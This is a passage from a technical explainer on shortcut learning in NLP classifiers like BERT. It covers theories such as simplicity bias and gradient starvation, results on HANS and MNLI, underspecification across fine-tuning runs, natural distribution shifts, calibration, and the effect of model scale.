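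After training, the researchers shuffled the values of the first coordinate among the examples, and the networks' ability to separate the labels fell to chance. When they shuffled the other 49 coordinates instead, the networks still separated the labels perfectly. With images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photo of a car or truck, the networks likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

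The networks depended on the first coordinate alone even when Shah and colleagues made it unreliable, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy. As a result, they were less accurate than they could have been, even on data from the training distribution. The researchers call this preference for simple features *simplicity bias*.

We can't measure how simple a feature of a sentence pair is by counting straight pieces. Checking word overlap seems simpler than working out who visited whom, but only in an intuitive sense.

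*Gradient starvation* is the name for what happened to w_m in the two-weight model, where learning one feature removed most of the gradient for the other. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to features that occur at different frequencies. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a more general theory. They write s_i for the strength of feature i and z_j for how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

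dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

In words, making feature i stronger in the data leaves the trained network less responsive to feature j.

One example is a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. If no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. Moving the points slightly, so that a straight line just fits between the classes, makes the network rely on the horizontal position and ignore the vertical one. The new boundary passes very close to the data, so small changes in the input can change the predicted class. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard methods against overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

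Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature is just as reliable in the test data, ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting to them. Starvation does harm only when the strong feature stops predicting the label.

MNLI looks like a dataset where this could happen. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) charts how readily a RoBERTa model learns each training example and suggests that most of them are easy. Once the model gets these easy examples right, they contribute little to further learning. In their survey, Du and colleagues also describe a reading-comprehension study in which models learned the shortcut in the first few training iterations, which affected whether they later found more robust features.

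The mathematical proofs apply only to networks much simpler than BERT. Shah and colleagues prove simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of their dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature, and they define the bias rigorously, but again for one hidden layer. Pezeshki and colleagues prove their theorem for two labels and two features, in a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights. BERT-base has twelve layers and starts from pre-trained weights that already encode a lot about language. These results therefore suggest a mechanism for BERT, but it has to be checked by experiment.

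### Why a perfect feature can still lose

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that training for longer does not necessarily stop a model from relying on the shortcut, although it does in the two-weight model.

The usual statistical explanation of shortcuts is that when the meaning feature is sometimes wrong, the shortcut adds information, so the best possible predictor on the training distribution uses both. This explanation fails when the meaning feature is always right, because the best predictor then ignores the shortcut. Puli and colleagues investigated why training still produces models that use the shortcut in that case.

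Their example adds noise to the two-weight model. The shortcut has size 10 and is right 90% of the time, the perfect feature has size 1, and another 298 features are random numbers unrelated to the label. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples for up to 50,000 epochs, and it classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around one billionth. On test data in which the shortcut is right only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 30% on examples where it conflicts, or roughly 36% overall (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30).

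When a straight boundary can separate the training data perfectly, many boundaries usually can. Earlier work proved that gradient descent on this loss moves towards one of them, the *max-margin* solution. An example's margin, yf, is the size of its score, positive if the predicted label is correct and negative if it is wrong. The max-margin solution has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

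In the two-weight model, this solution is w_s = 0 and w_m = 5. The shortcut gets zero weight because, without noise, the model can get the conflicting examples right only by using the meaning feature, while noise gives it another way to do so.

With a shortcut of size 10, a weight of only 0.1 gives the agreeing examples a margin of 1, while the perfect feature would need a weight of 1. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on the conflicting examples, but the model can memorise these because there are only about a hundred. For each of the 298 noise features, it can multiply the feature's value in each conflicting example by that example's label, and use the sum over these examples as the feature's weight. The score of a conflicting example then includes its label times the sum of its own squared noise values, which is about 298, and this pushes the score towards the correct answer. The other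 products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the model can correct the conflicting examples with little effect on the rest. This doesn't help with new conflicting examples, because their noise is different.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution gives the shortcut more influence than the perfect feature when the conflicting examples make up less than a tenth of the training data and both the number of noise features and the size of the shortcut are large enough. The model then classifies new conflicting examples correctly at most half the time. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so the explanation does not require the model to have too many weights. Puli and colleagues prove this only for linear models, and they do not specify how many noise features or how large a shortcut is needed.

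Some evidence suggests that the mechanism matters in practice. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a model labels as toxic or not. Changing the loss to discourage large margins raised the model's accuracy on its worst subgroup from 60% to between 68% and 70%.

They also criticise the other two theories. Simplicity bias describes which features a network learns early but doesn't explain why it fails to learn better ones later. In their example, both features are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition. They write that the theory of gradient starvation makes an assumption that their example violates. Still, all three explanations could apply to a large network.

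MNLI probably falls between the two cases. In principle, the meaning of the sentences determines the label, which is the case Puli and colleagues study. But some of the official labels are doubtful, and BERT often gets the meaning wrong. When a model can't reliably determine what a sentence means, a cue that is right nine times out of ten helps it predict the label, so the ordinary statistical explanation applies.

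### The few training examples that contradict the shortcut

If the two-weight model describes BERT reasonably well, the conflicting training examples should matter far out of proportion to their number, and BERT should learn them late. Tu and colleagues tested both predictions.

They counted 727 MNLI training pairs that are not entailments although every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (The earlier HANS work counted 261, presumably because it matched words differently.) To measure how much such pairs contribute to accuracy on HANS, they removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy fell as they removed more, and most pre-trained models scored close to 50% once 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, was gone. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not change accuracy.

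Whatever success BERT has on HANS therefore depends on a small part of its training data. The 25,000 non-entailments removed far outnumber the 727 with complete overlap, so BERT may also be learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap. But removing so many non-entailments also makes the overlap rule more reliable in the remaining data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing useful examples from that of strengthening the shortcut.

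Pre-training seems to make these examples more useful. BERT-base fine-tuned on the full MNLI data from random starting weights scored 67.9% on MNLI but only 49.9% on HANS. The pre-trained model saw the same conflicting pairs and reached 62.5% on HANS. Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps a model to generalise from a few counterexamples but not to handle patterns missing from the fine-tuning data.

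The second prediction also holds. The researchers tracked the non-entailment pairs with at least 80% word overlap while BERT trained. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss did. On held-out MNLI data, accuracy on such pairs levelled off around the tenth epoch, whereas overall accuracy stopped rising around the fifth. Most people fine-tuned BERT for three or four epochs, so they stopped while the model was still learning from the examples that contradict the shortcut.

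The rise in BERT's accuracy on held-out pairs similar to the conflicting training pairs supports the two-weight model more than the memorisation account, at least for part of training. If BERT had only memorised the conflicting training pairs, that accuracy would not have risen. But it stopped rising before the shortcut was gone. Even with up to 20 epochs, BERT-base got only 62.5% on HANS, so BERT may generalise from some of the conflicting pairs and memorise the others.

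On PAWS-QQP, longer training helped much less, and BERT reached only 36.1%. QQP has 247 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words, which may be too few for such a difficult pattern. To compare the difficulty of the two challenge sets, Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each, using up to 11,990 examples. The models quickly reached 100% on held-out HANS pairs but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with all the examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and their grammar is more complex. The number of conflicting examples needed therefore depends on how hard it is to learn why the shortcut fails.

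### One dataset, a hundred different solutions

The same training procedure can produce models that generalize differently. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, for three epochs each time. All the resulting models scored about 84% on MNLI, but their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

The spread was similar for three of the other four constructions in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it:

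| Premise / hypothesis | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw." / "The banker called the tourists." | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | 12% | 45% | 72% |
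| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Only on passives did every run fail, perhaps because the nouns and the verb come in the same order in both sentences.

When many different solutions fit the training data and the usual test data about equally well, the training set-up is *underspecified*. The data and the training method then don't determine how the model behaves on other inputs. That behavior depends on something nobody chose on purpose, such as the order of the examples. Many different solutions can fit MNLI because it has few pairs that conflict with the shortcut. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI development examples.

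McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many local minima (settings of the weights where no small change lowers it) and that training is about equally likely to end at any of them. All hundred runs started from the same pre-trained weights, and they expect the results would vary even more if pre-training were repeated for each run.

Picking the run with the best ordinary test score doesn't solve the problem, because differences between runs' scores are mostly luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on a small paraphrase dataset. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but Jordan estimates that it would be only 0.21 points with unlimited test data from the same distribution. The runs that scored in the top 15% on one held-out set beat the average by only 0.09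 points on another.

Under distribution shift, training runs do differ in true accuracy. Jordan also trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Their true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on photos of the same kind and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects, more than seven times as much. Jordan found the same pattern on two other shifted image sets and leaves the cause open. Underspecification could explain it, since training controls a model's behaviour much more tightly on photos than on sketches. Even on sketches, the variation is much smaller than BERT's on subject-object swaps, where the standard deviation is 17 points.

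### Do the solutions form separate groups?

The hundred runs could be spread evenly between using the overlap rule and not using it, or they could fall into distinct groups. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this by mixing the weights of pairs of models. If θ_A and θ_B are the complete sets of weights of two runs, then

θ_α = α × θ_A + (1 − α) × θ_B

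is a model that lies on the straight line between them, with α running from 0 to 1. They measured the loss L of these mixtures on ordinary MNLI data. The height of the barrier between two runs is the largest value, over all α, of

L(θ_α) − [α × L(θ_A) + (1 − α) × L(θ_B)]

If there is no barrier, the loss along the path between the two runs never rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at its ends, and both runs lie in the same low-loss region, or basin.

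Juneja and colleagues took the five runs that did best on the conflicting word-overlap pairs in HANS and the five that did worst. They found little or no barrier between two of the best runs or between two of the worst, but between a good run and a bad one, the loss rose in the middle. This is surprising because the barrier is in the loss on MNLI, where all the runs perform about equally well. They then grouped all the runs using only the barriers measured on MNLI data, and the groups predicted accuracy on the HANS pairs. Similar groups among models trained on QQP predicted accuracy on PAWS-QQP.

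The two groups of models seem to differ partly in which shortcut they use. The smaller group treats a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The larger group does better on the word-overlap pairs but tends to follow the rule that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. Using this rule requires some knowledge of sentence structure, but it still gives wrong answers. For example, applying it to "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" leads to the wrong conclusion that the senators ran.

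The basins also limit what longer training can do. When Juneja and colleagues followed models during fine-tuning on QQP, those near the edge of the shortcut group sometimes drifted towards the other group, but those near the centre moved closer to it. If BERT trained on MNLI behaves in the same way, the rise on HANS that Tu and colleagues saw may come mostly from runs near the edge, or from improvements within a basin. Their published averages over five runs don't show which. Some improvement within a basin does seem possible, because mixtures of two shortcut models had a lower loss on the HANS pairs than either model did.

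The two kinds of model differ mainly in their last layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst of the hundred runs and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining two models from the same group barely lowered accuracy on MNLI, wherever they were joined. Joining a good run to a bad one also barely lowered accuracy if the join came early, but accuracy dropped significantly if more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model.

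In a twelve-layer BERT, this means the outputs of the first nine layers are nearly interchangeable between runs that tell subjects from objects fairly often and runs that hardly ever do. This fits the view that the poor runs still have the information about sentence structure but don't use it in their last few layers.

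## How much accuracy is lost under the shifts met in deployment?

BERT usually loses much less accuracy under natural shifts than on challenge sets. A *natural shift* is an ordinary difference in the data, such as a new genre or website, that nobody designed to defeat a shortcut. BERT lost 22 to 56 points on the five challenge sets behind the "more than 20%" figure, but it lost nothing when researchers moved it from telephone conversations to letters, or from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Japanese ones. Some natural shifts do lower its accuracy by more than 10 points, and even when the average loss is small, the loss can be large for some groups of users.

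### Why the data change after launch

A random split satisfies the IID assumption because the training and test examples are shuffled together before they are divided. Texts that arrive after a product launches can't be part of that shuffle, so the assumption may not hold for them.

Deployed models often process texts from a different source than their training data. A team may train a question-answering system on Wikipedia, where labelled data already exist, and then run it on product reviews. In a test of this change, described below, a large version of BERT lost about 12 points.

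Language also changes over time. New names and slang appear, and sometimes the correct label changes too, as when a claim about who is prime minister stops being true. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, call a change in the relation between input and label concept shift. But time doesn't always lower accuracy. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked for shifts that make models worse when they built *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts. They report that shifts over time in Amazon and Yelp reviews didn't make models worse at classifying sentiment.

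Users also differ from one another. One Amazon customer may write "good" with four stars and another with five. The WILDS version of the Amazon data therefore tests models on reviewers absent from the training data. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) uses a version with 5,008 reviewers for training and 1,334 others for testing. The official score is the 10th-percentile accuracy. Reviewers are ranked by the model's accuracy on their reviews, and the score is the accuracy a tenth of the way up from the bottom, so a model can't score high by doing well only on typical customers.

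A product can also change the mix of inputs that reach its classifier. If a fact-checking service receives only claims that readers have flagged as doubtful, a higher proportion of them will be false than in FEVER. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested the effect of changing the mix alone by reweighting the items in existing benchmarks without adding new ones. The scores of large language models shifted by as much as 10%, and some models moved by as many as five places in a ranking of 14.

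Finally, people adapt to a classifier. Someone whose comments keep being removed because of one word will misspell it, and job applicants will copy phrases that get past a CV filter. A shortcut then becomes less reliable because the classifier uses it. A dataset collected before the classifier was deployed can't contain these reactions, so an ordinary benchmark can't measure their effect.

### Can theory limit the loss?

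Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved an upper limit on the error after a shift in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to tasks with two labels. If H is the set of classifiers that a training method can choose from, then every classifier in H satisfies

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ

D measures how much the inputs have changed. Take two classifiers h and h′ from H, and compute how often they disagree on the old inputs and how often they disagree on the new ones. D is the largest difference between these two rates that any pair in H can produce:

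D = max | P_new(h ≠ h′) − P_old(h ≠ h′) |

In the original theorem, D is half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new datasets that any single classifier in H could achieve. It is large if no classifier in H suits both datasets, for example because the labels mean something different in the new one.

The bound is rarely useful for a model like BERT, whose H contains every classifier that 110 million weights can express. Suppose one classifier in H always answers yes, and another answers yes to 95% of Wikipedia passages but only 5% of Reddit posts. They disagree on 5% of the Wikipedia passages and 95% of the Reddit posts, so D is at least 0.9. If BERT's error on Wikipedia is 10%, the bound on its Reddit error is at least 100%.

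D can also be large when a shift is harmless. A classifier could probably tell telephone conversations from letters easily, yet BERT lost no accuracy between them. Computing λ requires labels for the new data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the new error directly.

### From one kind of text to another

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, measured natural shifts with seven datasets. They either split a dataset by source or topic, or paired it with a similar one. For example, SST-2 has short film reviews by critics, and IMDb has full-length reviews by the public. Here are some of their results for BERT-base, with the score of a model trained on the new source for comparison:

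| Trained on | Tested on | Score on own source | Score on new source | Score of a model trained on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDb film reviews | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 |
| IMDb film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| MNLI telephone calls | MNLI letters | 81.4 | 82.3 | |
| MNLI telephone calls | MNLI face-to-face talk | 81.4 | 80.8 | |
| CNN questions | Daily Mail questions | 53.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 |
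| Daily Mail questions | CNN questions | 48.2 | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Headlines | Sentences from news | 87.0 | 69.9 | 78.8 |
| Sentences from news | Headlines | 78.8 | 73.0 | 87.0 |

(The scores are accuracy for film reviews and MNLI, and the share of exactly correct answers for the CNN and Daily Mail questions. In the last two rows, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100.)

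The losses were even smaller on restaurant reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT on reviews of one kind of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese) and tested it on the other three. Across the twelve combinations, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average and never by more than 2.0.

The CNN and Daily Mail rows show why the accuracy gap is a poor measure of a shift's effect. BERT loses 6.5 points when it moves from CNN to the Daily Mail but gains 3.6 in the other direction, because the CNN questions are easier. The last column removes this difference in difficulty by comparing models on the same questions. Training on the other outlet instead of the one being tested lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on Daily Mail questions and by 1.4 on CNN questions. For the similarity task, the same comparison reverses which direction has the larger drop. The drop from headlines to news sentences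 shrinks from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the drop in the opposite direction grows from 5.8 to 14.0.

When BERT was trained to predict the star ratings of Amazon products, it lost little accuracy when the products changed from one kind of clothing to a related kind, but much more when they changed from baby clothes to music.

Older models did much worse. An LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, had a similarity score of 66.2 on headlines but −1.9 on the news sentences, so its ratings there were useless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that BERT is more robust partly because it was pre-trained on large and varied text.

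### New questions for an old benchmark

Two datasets usually differ in more than their texts, since different people wrote the questions under different instructions. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, kept almost everything but the texts the same. They closely followed the procedure used to build SQuAD, a benchmark in which each answer is a stretch of a Wikipedia passage, and had crowd workers write new questions about Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. For example, one newspaper passage mentions "Robert F. Kennedy's family: 11 kids", and the question is how many kids he had.

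They then ran more than 100 existing models on the four new test sets, each with about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. The score, F1, measures how well the words of a model's answer match those of a correct one. To check whether the new questions were harder, they answered about 1,000 from each set themselves, after practising on 500.

| F1 lost compared with the original SQuAD | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
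|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| BERT-Large | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| People | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia questions are a better baseline than the original ones because they were produced by the same procedure as the other new sets. BERT-Large scored 90.8 on them and 80.8 on Amazon, a loss of 10.0 points. The researchers scored 92.4 and 92.1, a loss of 0.3. Almost all of the drop on Amazon therefore comes from a weakness of the model, not from harder questions.

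It's unclear what this weakness is. Questions on the Reddit and Amazon passages more often require knowledge of the world to connect the wording of the question with that of the passage (20.3% and 18.8% of a hand-checked sample, against 8.3% in SQuAD). But the mix of reasoning types explained almost none of the drop when Miller and colleagues used it to predict the models' scores. Answer type and sentence grammar explained only a little. The cause could be a shortcut that works on Wikipedia or unfamiliar vocabulary and style, and their experiment can't distinguish between these.

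### How representative are the benchmarks?

*GLUE-X*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), seems to support the "more than 20%" claim for natural shifts also. They fine-tuned 19 models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 other datasets. BERT-base's average score fell from 82.1 to 64.1, a loss of 18.0 points, or 21.9% of its original score.

BERT's out-of-distribution average is 16.0 points below the human annotators' 80.1, and two tasks account for more than half of that shortfall. BERT was 27 points behind the humans on a small entailment task called RTE and 41 behind on judging whether sentences are grammatical. It was within about 3 points of them on sentiment and on question-passage pairs. One of the two test sets for RTE is HANS, a challenge set. The grammar task is scored on a correlation scale that isn't comparable with accuracy, and even the humans scored only 59.0 on it.

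The typical loss also depends on which shifts researchers choose to include. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a substantial drop in performance. Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, considered earlier tests too easy and built BOSS, a benchmark with one training source and three deliberately challenging new sources per task. Benchmarks like these are useful for comparing models, but they overstate how much accuracy models would lose under a randomly chosen shift.

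In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) reviewed 177 publications to find the tests other researchers were using. They selected 101 pairs of training and test sets and fine-tuned 19 models, none of them BERT. For 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on the usual test data and stayed within 3% of that score on the new source. Accuracy still fell clearly on many other pairs, including almost all of those for paraphrase detection and claim checking. Every test set on which accuracy fell below 44% was a challenge set.

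All these studies use datasets that researchers collected and labelled, not inputs from a deployed product. Kumar and Mishra describe the evaluation of robustness under real-world conditions as still fragmented, with no common metrics or benchmarks. A company that wants to know how much accuracy its model loses has to label a sample of its own inputs.

### Why challenge sets give larger losses

BERT can rely heavily on a shortcut and still lose little under a natural shift. Half of the pairs in HANS conflict with the overlap rule, compared with fewer than 0.07% in MNLI's training data. Suppose that the share is 1% in a new source, and that BERT is right on 12% of these pairs, as on HANS, and on 84% of the rest. Its accuracy is then

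0.99 × 84 + 0.01 × 12 = 83.3%

which is a loss of only 0.7 points. A score that stays the same between telephone calls and letters is therefore no evidence that BERT has stopped using word overlap.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2022) argued that researchers read too much into failures of this kind. After a few citations, a result for an old or weak model on deliberately difficult examples can become a claim about what language models in general can't do. Gupta and colleagues note that Bowman also criticised the continued use of BERT-base as a baseline when a single graphics processor could fine-tune larger and better models. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly chose natural shifts because examples designed to fool a model often have little to do with its performance in practice.

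The HANS gap may be a poor forecast of everyday accuracy if few cases conflict with the overlap rule, but those cases can still matter more than all the others if mistakes on them are especially harmful. Suppose a system checks summaries of medical reports, and one pair in a thousand conflicts with the rule. BERT gets 88% of the conflicting pairs wrong and 16% of the rest. If a mistake on a conflicting pair does 1,000 times as much harm as any other mistake (say, because the summary reverses a diagnosis), then the expected harm per thousand pairs is 880 units from the one conflicting pair and about 160 from the other 999.

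The share of cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer can also grow. A spammer who discovers the shortcut will send as many of these cases as possible, and the challenge set then resembles the real traffic. Bowman's argument is stronger in deployments where errors on the exceptions don't cause serious harm and no one is trying to fool the model.

### When the average hides the loss

Conflicting cases may also be concentrated in texts about particular groups of people. In CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, toxicity correlates with the demographic groups a comment mentions. A model can therefore learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. A model with that shortcut might flag this comment from the data, which few people would call toxic: "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses."

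The WILDS version combines eight demographic groups with the two labels to get 16 subgroups. Its official score is the *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any subgroup. In Puli and colleagues' experiment on large margins, ordinary training produced a worst-group accuracy of 60%.

A subgroup like this may hardly affect the average. Suppose it makes up 2% of comments and the model is right on 92% of the rest. The average accuracy is then

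0.98 × 92 + 0.02 × 60 = 91.4%

The subgroup lowers the average by 0.6 points, but the model's accuracy on it is 32 points lower than on other comments. If the site attracts a different audience and the subgroup grows to 20% of comments, average accuracy falls to 85.6% even though the model hasn't changed.

Worst-group accuracy is useful because average accuracy can't fall below it under any mixture of the 16 subgroups, as long as accuracy within each subgroup stays the same. This guarantee doesn't extend to new groups or new kinds of comment. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy. With 500 comments in a subgroup, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the lowest of 16 scores tends to be below that subgroup's true accuracy by chance.

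### Does a better benchmark score carry over?

In the SQuAD experiment, models that did better on the original test also did better on the new sources, and the relation was nearly linear. The slope was 1.02 for the *New York Times*, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon, so an extra point on SQuAD came with about 1.4 extra points on Amazon. The gap narrows as models improve: BiDAF, an older model, scored 77.2 on SQuAD and lost 21.0 points on Amazon, while BERT-Large scored 92.7 and lost 11.9.

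The lines explain between 89% and 97% of the variation in scores on the three new sources. The fit for Amazon improves from 89% to 94% after a probit transformation, which replaces each score x with Φ⁻¹(x), the value on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

Such a line predicts a model's score on the new source from its SQuAD score. It also gives a stricter test of robustness, because a model must score above the line, not just improve on both test sets, to count as unusually robust. People scored well above the line on all the new sources. On Reddit and Amazon, the best model trained on five additional question-answering datasets also scored well above it, but many other models with the same extra training stayed close to the line.

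Several results don't fit a linear relation between scores on the original test data and scores on new data. XLNet, the model with the top SQuAD score, lost nearly 10 points of F1 on *New York Times* articles, far more than other models with similar SQuAD scores, including other versions of XLNet. In GLUE-X, the relation was roughly linear for most tasks, but on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, models with higher original scores tended to do worse on new data. After training on MRPC, the smallest T5 model scored 71.6 on new data, compared with 65.2 for the much larger RoBERTa-large.

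A line through models of very different quality is also little help in predicting how models with nearly equal scores will differ under shift. After training on IMDb, an LSTM scored 89.9% and BERT-base 91.8% on IMDb, but on SST-2 they scored 63.7% and 87.6%, so the gap grew from under 2 points to about 24. On a graph of subject-object swap accuracy against MNLI accuracy, the hundred BERT runs would form an almost vertical column, because their MNLI scores are nearly equal and their swap results are very different.

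### Does the model's confidence give a warning?

A loss of accuracy would do less damage if the model's confidence fell too, because the product could then pass uncertain cases to a person. Confidence here means the probability that the model assigns to the label it chooses. A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the answers in which it has 80% confidence, and so on at every level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

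ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

A model can be well calibrated on the usual test data and still be overconfident where a shortcut fails. Suppose a model answers "entailment" with 89% confidence whenever the overlap rule applies. On data like MNLI's training set, the rule is right in 89% of these cases, so the model's confidence matches its accuracy. On HANS the rule is right half of the time, so the same confidence is 39 points too high.

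Bihani and Rayz (2025) claim in *The Reliability Paradox* that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT and four related models on eight classification datasets. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if words that contributed most to it, as measured by Integrated Gradients, were also among the 5% of words most closely associated with the predicted label in the data. By this definition, BERT used shortcuts in 67% to 97% of its predictions, depending on the dataset.

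Their results don't support the claim very well. Across the five models, more shortcut use goes with lower calibration error on three datasets and higher error on four, while on the last dataset all five models have the same error. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, BERT uses the most shortcuts and has by far the worst calibration. The definition also counts words like "awesome" in a favourable review as shortcuts, though they are often good evidence.

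Some of the calibration errors are also hard to believe. On SST-2, the model DeBERTa has an error of 0.47 although its F1 is about 95%. With two labels, confidence in the chosen label is never below 50%, so DeBERTa would have to be almost undecided about nearly every review it labels correctly. The calculation may have used the probability of one fixed label instead of the chosen one.

Low confidence does help detect texts unrelated to the task. Hendrycks and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2 and tested them on other texts, such as newsgroup posts and image captions. They set the confidence threshold to catch 95% of these unrelated texts, then counted how many genuine film reviews it also flagged. BERT-base wrongly flagged an average of 33% of the reviews, compared with 92% for an LSTM. At that threshold, a product that sent flagged inputs to a person would send about a third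 of its ordinary inputs.

Conflicting examples are probably harder to catch this way than newsgroup posts, because they look like ordinary inputs and contain a cue that makes the model confident. Yu and colleagues describe another kind of warning, which predicts accuracy on unlabelled data from how much models agree. It would fail if the models shared a shortcut. The hundred BERT runs, for example, almost always gave the same wrong answer for passive sentences that conflict with the overlap rule.

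## Do larger and newer models still show the gap?

Larger and newer language models usually lose much less accuracy than BERT-base on the old challenge sets when they answer from a prompt, but many still do worse on examples where a shortcut fails than on those where it works. Fine-tuning is riskier, as two newer models fine-tuned on part of MNLI got fewer than half of the HANS pairs right where the shortcut fails.

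### Size and pre-training

BERT-base still did badly on HANS in recent fine-tuning experiments. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned it on MNLI ten times, averaging 84% accuracy on MNLI and 52% on HANS. It answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS pairs, which works out to about 97% accuracy on the agreeing pairs and 7% on the conflicting ones. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS.

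Larger models do better. *Generalization in NLI* compares BERT models of several sizes with RoBERTa and ALBERT. The researchers fine-tuned each model on MNLI with a standard training program and again with one they wrote themselves:

| Model | Weights (millions) | MNLI, standard program | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
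| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy on MNLI rises by 15 points while accuracy on HANS stays near 50%. Size seems to help on HANS only above some threshold. The number of weights is a poor guide to where that threshold lies, because ALBERT-base clears it with a tenth of BERT-base's weights. (ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so it is deeper than its size suggests.)

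Pre-training matters too. RoBERTa-base, which differs from BERT-base mainly in its pre-training, scores 19 points higher on HANS with the standard program. With the researchers' own program, the lead shrinks to about 9 points because BERT-base improves by 15 points without any change to the model. RoBERTa may therefore score higher partly because it is easier to fine-tune well. The researchers also note that they tested only one pre-trained copy of each model, and that the RoBERTa copy may have turned out better than the BERT one by chance.

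RoBERTa scores higher but still seems biased toward "entailment". The researchers took the MNLI training examples that were hardest for the models and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. This leaves fewer matching words, so a model that relies on overlap should answer "entailment" less often. Instead, accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 18 points for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on contradictions fell by 29 and 8. Both models seem to default to "entailment" when the noise obscures the details.

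### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Large language models can do a task without fine-tuning. The user writes a prompt that describes the task, either alone (zero-shot prompting) or with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). The model's weights don't change, so it has no chance to learn the regularities of 393,000 MNLI pairs.

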